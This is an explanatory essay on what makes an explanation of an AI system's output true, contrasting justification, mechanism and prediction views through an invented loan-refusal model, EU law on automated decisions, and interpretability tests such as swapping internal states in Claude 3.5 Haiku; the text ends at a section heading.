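# Explaining an AI system's output and predicting its behaviour: what makes an explanation true

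## What people ask for when they ask why a machine gave an output

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models whose workings few people can follow, and people who are refused credit or rated likely to reoffend based on such a model's output usually want to know why. Developers ask the same question when a model fails, and regulators ask it when somebody complains.

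A person who asks why a machine gave an output may want to know whether there is a good reason for it, what produced it, or what the system will do in other cases, such as with a different applicant or with the same applicant next year. People mix these requests freely when they explain themselves to one another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists predicting future decisions better, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading among the uses of human explanations. People also don't usually describe mechanisms. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that everyday explanations of human behaviour rarely mention anything neurological and still serve their purpose. The answers to these requests differ more for machines, because a convincing reason may have had no effect on the output, and something that predicts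 the outputs well may explain none of them.

### A trained model and its weights

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. When a bank uses one to decide on a loan, the input is a list of facts about the applicant, called features, and the output is a score. The bank approves or refuses the loan depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) represents such a function as f: ℝᵈ → ℝ, where d is the number of features. The function is not written by hand but produced by a training procedure, which adjusts internal numbers called weights until the outputs fit a body of past examples.

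Anyone with a model's weights and layout can compute its score for an application, but they may still not understand why the model gave that score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets a strict standard for openness, under which a person should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A short formula meets this standard, but a modern neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple connected units, does not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that the internal state of such a network can have millions of variables. Neural networks are also hard to interpret because of how their inputs interact. In a linear model, each input contributes separately to the result, whereas *Axe the X in XAI* (Páez) explains that in a neural network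 the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. Even a person who could see every weight would therefore not know how to read the weights in terms of income or age.

The weights contain no standard of fair lending, so they cannot show that refusing a loan was acceptable. Anyone with the weights can run the model on another loan application, but each run gives only one more output and doesn't explain what the outputs have in common.

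### A refused loan

An invented case is small enough to see whole. A bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list OR the applicant's income is below 30,000 a year. Otherwise it approves. The program always carries out both checks. A woman with an income of 28,000 and a listed postcode applies, and the model refuses her. These are the combinations that matter:

| Postcode | Income | Output |
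|---|---|---|
| listed | 28,000 | refusal (her case) |
| listed | 35,000 | refusal |
| not listed | 28,000 | refusal |
| not listed | 35,000 | approval |

She asks why, and the bank replies, "Your income was too low." This is true. An income under the limit is a sufficient condition for refusal, whatever the postcode, and most people would accept it as a lender's reason. But almost anyone would take the reply to mean that she would have been approved with an income of 35,000, which is false. If the bank had blamed the postcode instead, she might have moved house and still been refused.

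If she knew the full rule, she could answer every causal question about the decision. She would know which facts the model uses and which it doesn't, what effect each has alone, and that she would have to change both of the facts it uses to get a different decision. She would still have no reason to think a list of postcodes is a fair ground for refusing credit.

Now suppose an outside researcher, who cannot see the rule, fits a statistical predictor to several thousand past decisions. Suppose also that people from the listed postcodes mostly apply through two branches, and that low earners mostly ask for small loans. A predictor that used only the branch and loan size could then forecast most refusals, but it would contain no reason for any of them, because the bank's model doesn't use either fact. The short essay *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) quotes a similar comparison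 by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm. An engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction through physical models that other people can check.

### Justification, mechanism and the two ways an explanation can be good

A justification is a reason that would make an output acceptable, whether or not it caused the output. "Your income was too low" is one. "You have been in your job for only three months" could be another if true, even though the model never reads employment history. The mechanism is the series of internal steps that turn an input into an output. In this example, the system looks up the postcode, compares the income with 30,000, and refuses the applicant if either check fails.

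If the bank has a clerk or a second program write its letters of refusal, each letter is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account given after the output by a method or model that did not produce the output or that need not reflect how the system arrived at it. Such a letter can be correct, but its writer may aim to satisfy the reader. Lipton warned that people who tune post-hoc explanations to please an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. He compared this with the way institutions credit hiring and admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. The postcode list invites the same suspicion, because a postcode can easily serve as a proxy for race. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) lists access to forbidden information, or to a proxy for it,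 among the grounds for demanding an explanation.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to its audience, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. The paper also argued that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The loan applicant has the same problem, since a letter about her three months in the job and a letter about her income would look equally sensible to her, even though only one mentions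 anything the model used.

One way to test whether the letter about income is faithful is to try counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the original input, and see whether the output changes. If her income is raised to 35,000 and her postcode stays the same, the model still refuses, which counts against the letter. Changing only her postcode does not change the refusal either, so this test would imply that nothing in her application led to it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, because two causes are present and each would have been enough. A different test keeps her low income fixed and varies everything else. The letter about income passes this test because the model refuses every time, but the letter about her job fails both tests.

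Whether an explanation is judged faithful can depend on the choice of test, even when the whole mechanism is visible. In large models, it is not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

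Wachter and colleagues based a form of explanation on counterfactual inputs. In their loan example, the applicant is told that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. Such an explanation names some features and their values, gives other values for them, and states the result that the model would have returned with everything else unchanged. Ideally, it gives the smallest change that would alter the result. For the applicant on 28,000, that means an income of 30,000 and an unlisted postcode together. Wachter and colleagues said explicitly that this kind of explanation describes how the decision depends on outside facts and does not convey the system's internal logic. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

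### One output or the whole system

Doshi-Velez and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for a description, in terms people can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. They distinguish this from a general account of the rules an AI system follows, which they compare to explaining gravity or how to bake a cake. An explanation in their sense should let an observer answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different ones came out alike. The refused applicant can use the last question to compare her case with that of a neighbour who also earns 28,000 but whose postcode is not listed. The bank refused the neighbour too, which shows her that an unlisted postcode alone would not have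 changed the decision.

Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the whole function global. Páez says the usual way to get a global explanation is to build a simpler model M, perhaps a small decision tree, whose outputs approximate those of the original model f (M(x) ≈ f(x)). He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that the simpler model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. This problem doesn't arise for the bank's rule, which is short enough to serve as its own explanation.

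Local accounts have a different weakness, because people read them as general ones. Günther and colleagues imagine an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her, correctly, that it would have approved her with $14,000 in the account. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that a higher income will do no harm, and that being two years older will make no difference. None of this follows from what the bank told her. She cannot tell which sort of model the bank uses, and if the model has an irregular boundary between approvals and refusals, as a random forest (which pools the votes of many decision trees) can, each of these assumptions can fail while the explanation remains true.

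European law has had to decide what someone refused by an automated check can demand. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company apparently gave her an account of the wrong score. The full judgment, on the case-law site BAILII, reports the referring Austrian court's view that the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy.

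The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result might satisfy it. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and intelligible. She must also be able to understand which of her data the system used. On that reading, a bank that mentioned only income to the applicant with the listed postcode would probably not meet the requirement.

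### One word for several things

AI systems were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. Early programs known as expert systems could answer a "why" question by displaying the rule they had applied. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a system that says a tax cut is appropriate because its preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, are both present. Models that learn their weights from data have no such rule to display, so researchers developed many post-hoc techniques. These include feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, counterfactual explanations, and the analysis of a network's internal computations. Lawmakers also increased the demand for explanations. Lipton noted in 2016 that proposed European rules would give people a right to explanation, but that nobody had settled what form an explanation should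 take or how to prove it correct rather than "merely appeasing".

He also found that papers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. Later work tried to clarify the vocabulary. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates transparency (how a model functions inside) from post-hoc interpretation (how it behaved and why). Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes accounts that expose a model's inner workings, accounts that make an output understandable, stable generalisations about what the model does, and justifications for using it in its social setting. According to *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying XAI methods, people who ask for an explanation may want a reason, but they may also want to know why one thing happened and not another, what would have happened under other conditions, what they could realistically change, or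 how the model behaves overall. Even so, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) finds that the field still uses its terms largely interchangeably.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. These figures are rough, because the researchers made only 25 spot checks and their answers matched the model's in 88% of them. If the figures are close to correct, at least about 45% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining the goal of the explanation. The team also surveyed 34 practitioners, of whom 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation,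 and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

The loose vocabulary covers three views of what a true explanation is. People who care most about whether an output was acceptable tend to think an explanation should justify it. Those who want to know what produced the output think an explanation must describe the mechanism. Those who want to know what the system will do in the next case think that understanding it means being able to predict it.

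## The view that an explanation should justify the output

People who think an explanation should justify the output usually begin with human decision-makers. When a judge passes sentence or an official refuses a permit, the person affected can ask for reasons, compare them with the facts and the rules, and appeal if the reasons are bad. Nobody asks what was happening in the judge's brain. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans buildings above a certain height. To explain the ban, the council could offer scans of its members' brains from the run-up to the vote, or it could say that most members wanted to protect the area's recreation grounds and believed the ban would do so. A resident could do nothing with the scans, but she could dispute the stated reason, perhaps by showing that nobody plans to build near the grounds.

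Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same point about appeals in American federal courts. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated reasons are legally sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she reviews the opinion rather than the motive behind it. Similarly, people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this kind of trust to clinical trials and the standing of the bodies that approve drugs.

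Knowing the mechanism may not help, either. Babic and colleagues describe an algorithm for a kidney waiting list that weighs all the accepted medical factors properly but cuts the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car by a tenth. A patient who understood this algorithm perfectly would trust it less. They conclude that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. But the example also supports their opponents' view, because nobody could object to the rule about cars without first learning that the algorithm uses it, or at least noticing that drivers of red sports cars do worse than other patients.

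### Reasons and causes

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not anyone acts on them. In an example from Babic and colleagues, John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has a contagious disease, which he knows the blood service will test for. His wish explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

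A machine has no motives, but Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, suggest that the reasons that causally connect a model's input features to its prediction are roughly equivalent. On that reading, the refused loan applicant's low income is both a motivating and a normative reason. Her three months in the job could only be a normative reason. Her postcode is a motivating reason, but most people would want much more justification before accepting it as a normative one.

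### Zerilli's two conditions

Zerilli argues that an explanation is often enough for assessing a decision if it has the form of reasons for action and also lets people track how the system behaves. He does not think that just any respectable reason is enough.

Zerilli takes this form of explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, without following the electrons. Zerilli claims that something in a machine can play the role that beliefs play when we interpret people, though he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. Describing a system this way gives a short account that a layperson can judge. If a parole tool "believed" that Hispanic heritage and a sibling with a conviction for union picketing pointed to high risk, a prisoner who knew this could challenge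 the score in court without knowing anything about the network's weights. Similarly, researchers found that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Knowing this is enough to reject the classification, because snow is not a property of wolves.

He also argues that a human brain is opaque in the same way as a neural network. If machines take over jobs that people used to do, he therefore sees no reason to hold them to a radically different standard unless something special about the case requires it.

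The condition about tracking behaviour requires an explanation to let people predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, including on inputs new to the system. Zerilli's reason is that we cannot call an action justified without knowing why it was done, and we cannot know that unless the factors cited actually contributed to it. He takes factors to have contributed if we could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed. "Predictions thus serve to verify explanations", he writes.

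This concedes a lot to people who equate understanding a system with predicting it, because it rules out any reason that fails to predict the outputs, however well that reason would justify them. But Zerilli says that someone could simulate an agent, predict its behaviour with high confidence and still be no closer to understanding why it acted as it did. In his account, prediction is a way to check an explanation, but the explanation is meaningful because it gives reasons.

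But factors that predict an output need not be the factors that produced it. Zerilli cites a risk tool used in American criminal justice that took in 137 variables, though researchers could predict its output from age and number of previous convictions alone. A useful account can therefore be short, but the tool may still have used the other 135 variables. In the loan example, the researcher who forecast refusals from branch and loan size could recast the finding as a reason: the bank believes that customers of these two branches are bad risks and wants to avoid bad risks. This explanation has the right form and predicts most refusals, but an applicant who switched branches because of it would be no better off.

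Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both correlated with race, and an explanation says that the score was high because of race. He calls that explanation somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It might well help a campaigner looking for unequal treatment, but it would not help a prisoner who needs to know which entry in his file to correct.

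He accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. Engineers need one to repair a malfunction, and a reviewer may need one when the reason is clear but baffling. For instance, a model may predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, and a reviewer who did not know this could not tell whether to follow the model's recommendation.

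### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people often can't report the causes of their own decisions, which complicates the comparison with judges and officials. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of people choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers asked. An even spread would have put 13 people on the rightmost pair and about 21 chose it, so position probably made the difference for only some of them. No individual shopper could have seen this pattern, because it exists only across the group.

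For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and about a quarter including suspicions they voiced later. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of them praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. The participants' explanations in these cases cannot have been reports of what caused their choice.

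Both camps can use these results. For defenders of justification, they show that we already live with decision-makers who cannot report their own causes. Babic and colleagues describe the human mind as much like a black box, and infer that courts are right to review the quality of the reasons given. Opponents infer that a person can be sincere and convincing and still be wrong about why they did something, so a convincing account from a machine is no evidence about its workings either. (Whether language models' accounts of themselves fare any better is a question for experiments on those models.)

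Babic and Cohen also deny that machines should be excused as judges are. They argue that we excuse judges because we cannot require the impossible, but a designer can choose a model simple enough for anyone to see its real reasons. This is a good reply where such a model would be adequate. Where only a large neural network would be adequate, the reply amounts to advice not to use one, and they accept that this can reduce accuracy.

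The stockings example is a particular problem for Zerilli. The shoppers' reasons had the right form, but guessing the rightmost pair would have predicted the next shopper's choice better than what earlier shoppers had said about quality. He asks that explanations of machines predict no worse than the explanations human decision-makers give, and he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well the human explanations predict. If they predict as badly as the shoppers' did, his standard rules out very little. Choosing stockings is very different from writing a judgment, and the evidence on judges is less settled. Babic and Cohen cite a 2011 study which found that extraneous factors such as food breaks affected parole decisions, along with a published criticism of it.

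### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign or end a contract.

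Lawyers have disagreed about what information this means. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) report broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable. They quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection demands a justification rather than an account of the decision's heuristics. The GDPR gives people a right to contest many of these decisions, and they need grounds to do so. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding in the way the articles are.

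In the Austrian phone customer's case, the company and the court's expert interpreted the same words very differently. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The Austrian court's expert wanted her to have the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the accuracy of what it told her.

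The Court of Justice asked for the procedure and principles actually applied, which means an outline of the mechanism. A letter that gave an excellent reason the system had never used would therefore fail. The Court suggested a counterfactual but did not require one, and it did not require the company to show that its scoring was fair. The right still serves the purpose that defenders of justification care about, because the Court says that the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

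Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of an AI system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This requires less detail about the mechanism than the Court required under the GDPR, since the system's "role" may only be its place in a chain of human steps. The main elements of a decision could be its reasons, so a justification might partly meet the requirement. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

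It is less clear than it was when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act as adopted set the date at 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so the delay doesn't obviously cover it, but the right depends on the same category of high-risk system. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face an argument about whether it applies yet.

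### Explanations from an interested party

Dun & Bradstreet had a commercial interest in saying little. Bordt and colleagues call such settings adversarial because the people who give and receive the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, knows the applicant may use its explanation against it. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting and will look for the most informative explanation they can find.

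The bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, described by 12 features. One method attributed much of the prediction to the first feature, while another ranked the ninth highest. A provider can choose among the methods, and can also adjust a method's settings, the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal, and sometimes the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. In a shorter account for general readers, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that tests can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the prediction, and would miss cleverer deceptions.

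The problem arises in the loan example without any special software. "Your income was too low" is true, but it is also the answer that best protects the bank, because it hides the list of postcodes. Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated model generally has no single true internal reason for its output. The bank's rule has no single deciding factor in this case either, but it can be stated briefly and in full, and a bank that published it would have no choice about which factors to mention. An explanation of a model with millions of weights always has to be shortened, so someone has to choose what to leave out.

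Babic and Cohen call explanations of this type "insincere-by-design". For example, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was turned down because he hadn't. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that explanation would have fitted the cases equally well. Babic and Cohen argue that popular explanation methods work like the clerk, because they fit a simple model to the area around one decision and present its terms as the reasons.

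People act on approximate explanations. In a hypothetical example, a law school uses a neural network to admit applicants based on their grades and entrance test scores. A straight line approximates the network well for average applicants, but someone with a test score of 175 would wrongly conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, because the network requires at least 3.4.

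The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the data, whether or not it was the actual reason for the decision. Babic and Cohen replied with two examples. In the first, one pilot flies behind another. The lead pilot may have several good reasons for slowing down, but the pilot behind has to know which one he acts on, or they may collide the next time the clouds thicken. In the second, a racist judge justifies each heavy sentence for a Black defendant by the defendant's lack of remorse, but never applies that test to white defendants. Each justification would be acceptable on its own, so only a comparison across cases would expose the judge.

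### Justifiability before explainability

Three years later the same two scholars, now with Savulescu, proposed putting justification first. Babic and colleagues still regard post-hoc explanations as rationalisations and favour simple models where these are practical. Where they are not, they argue, people affected by automated decisions have a claim to a justification rather than an explanation. A system is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. People, not software, should make that case, and for many decisions they would do so only on request, much as courts hear appeals.

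Babic and colleagues use a kidney queue of 100 patients as their test case. The first 50 patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. A post-hoc method might tell him which features lowered his place. Babic and colleagues would ask how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, how many good years it would give him compared with the others, and whether race affected the ranking. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this queue, though they allow that a random draw might be defensible in some emergencies, whatever pattern it produced.

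The proposal deals fairly well with the charge of insincerity. The clerk was wrong to present a guess as the judge's reason, and someone who says only that a decision is defensible makes no such claim. Babic and Cohen recommended this in 2023, writing that the clerk should admit to not knowing the judge's reason and then give grounds on which the decision could stand. But the proposal does not resolve the objection from the pilots example. Tom cannot learn from a justification what would move him up the queue, and Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may offer no practical recourse.

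Requiring a justification only partly protects against a self-interested provider. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people can produce false justifications, that a decision usually has more than one, and that a cynical institution could use them to placate the public. Their main safeguard is that giving a reason commits the decision-maker to a claim that others can challenge. This safeguard is weak in a single case, because the racist judge may cite a lack of remorse in a defendant who really has none. It is much stronger when someone examines the whole set of decisions, as the proposal encourages.

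For that examination, the critic needs facts about the system. To tell whether race affected Tom's ranking, someone must either find out what the algorithm uses or see how it ranks patients who differ in race and little else. In a footnote about judges, Babic and colleagues similarly concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal even if the written opinion were sound. The refused loan applicant also needs more facts, because she cannot tell from her letter that anything is wrong with "your income was too low". She would need the bank's decisions on other people, or a regulator who could see them. If those decisions showed that the bank also refuses people from the listed postcodes who earn 35,000, it would have to justify the list.

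## The view that an explanation must describe the mechanism

A slide rule multiplies numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lays lengths of log 2 and log 3 end to end and reads 6 at their combined length, log 6. The philosopher Carl Craver used this device to warn people who build simulations. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes his remark that two such sticks can simulate human skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply". Most people recall a times table and work through longer problems digit by digit. Explaining human multiplication by describing a slide rule would therefore give the right products but misdescribe how people reach them.

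Those who hold the mechanism view think an explanation of an AI system's output is true only if it describes the steps that produced the output. Zhao and colleagues cite a requirement that Craver and David Kaplan set for neuroscience: the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. The model may still leave out a lot of detail.

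The bank's loan program shows why this could matter to an applicant. It always carries out both checks. Suppose a second bank's program checks the postcode first, refuses at once if it is on the list, and reads the income only if it is not. The two programs give the same output for every possible applicant. But the second never reads the income of the woman who earns 28,000 and has a listed postcode, so "Your income was too low" describes part of what happened at the first bank and nothing that happened at the second. The Court of Justice wanted people to be able to understand which of their data a system used, and for her the answer differs between the banks.

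### Four conditions on an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, is the research field most committed to this view. Some networks do well on inputs that were not in their training data, so they must have learned regularities from that data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the resulting internal structure is already an implicit explanation of a network's outputs, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They define an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

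A "model-level" explanation concerns the neural network, not the software around it. A chatbot contains a network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, a procedure for choosing among them, and often search tools or other programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their field focuses on the network partly because of historical accident. This focus is limiting because people deal with whole systems, and an account of one network may explain little about several networks working together.

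An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen, so the pen fell" puts the causes in the right order, but it is not an ontic explanation because there is no aether. It is harder to say what exists inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for whether a pattern of activity represents a property of the input, such as "the first number ends in 6". The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent the input by inserting the pattern where it does not belong.

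A causal-mechanistic explanation must go from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod grew longer because metals expand when heated" cites a law. The mechanism is that the heated atoms vibrate more, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. This condition also excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". It excludes the reasons that Zerilli wanted too, because "the parole tool believed that a sibling's conviction pointed to high risk" leaves out every step between the prisoner's file and the score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say only that such explanations are of a different kind, not that they are worthless.

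Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. This condition is easy to meet in principle, because researchers can read and change every number inside a network they have access to.

### Matching outputs and matching internal states

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps.

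The difference is easy to write down. Let M be the model, D the range of inputs under study, and E an explanation precise enough to run as a program. E is behaviourally faithful if

E(x) = M(x) for inputs x from D.

As M processes x, each layer i produces a list of numbers, its activations, which can be written aᵢ(x). Running E gives its own prediction of that internal state, sᵢ(x). E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that

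sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x) at every layer i, for inputs x from D.

The words "to the extent that" make this a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold for a close enough match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, arguing that people can interpret a network only to a chosen level of precision, on a chosen measure, and that both choices depend on their purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can tolerate a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

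Anyone can match a network's internal states exactly by recording every calculation it performs on one input. Such a record also proves what output the network gives for that input, but reading it would not help people understand the network any better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that compress the computation into something short enough for people to grasp, so every useful explanation leaves something out.

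An explanation can match a system's internal states even if those states did not affect the output. If the bank's program copied each applicant's age into a log that no later step read, an explanation that mentioned the age would match a real internal state, but the age would have had no effect on the decision. Researchers have to change a state to find out whether the rest of the system uses it.

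### Replacing an internal state

The usual test of a mechanistic explanation is to insert an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. If the explanation is right about what that state contains, it predicts how the output will change.

Two programs can compute (a + b) × c in different ways. One adds a and b, then multiplies the sum by c. The other multiplies a and b each by c, then adds the products. They give the same output for all numbers, so the explanation "it adds first, then multiplies" is behaviourally faithful to both. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, both output 20, but the first program computes 5 as an intermediate value, while the second computes 8 and 12.

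The tester then runs both programs on a second input, a = 5, b = 1 and c = 10. The program that adds first gets 6 as its intermediate result, and the other gets 50 and 10. The tester runs each program on the first input again, but overwrites its intermediate results with those from the second input. If the explanation is true, there should be a state that holds the sum, and replacing it should give 6 × 4 = 24, because the sum now comes from the second input and the multiplier still comes from the first.

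| Program | State replaced | Output | Output the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds first | 5 becomes 6 | 24 | 24 |
| multiplies first | 8 becomes 50 | 62 | 24 |
| multiplies first | 12 becomes 10 | 18 | 24 |
| multiplies first | both | 60 | 24 |

The explanation passes for the program that adds first. It fails for the other program, whichever state the tester replaces, even though it correctly predicted all of that program's ordinary outputs. In the last row, the tester replaces everything, so the program gives the second input's own answer, (5 + 1) × 10 = 60, and the tester learns nothing about the steps. A neural network's internal states are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so most of the work in testing one is finding the part of the state to replace.

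In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. The researchers located activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity that represented California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used an intermediate step about the state. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so the two-step account is true but incomplete.

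Some of these tests are weaker than others. In a related experiment on opposites, the researchers had to insert the replacement activity at about four times its natural strength before the output changed. They used six times. A network pushed that far may be in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes more formal tests for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six circuits from earlier research, those built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them "to varying degrees". This suggests that a correct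 account can pass the tests, and that published accounts of trained models are probably often only partly correct.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

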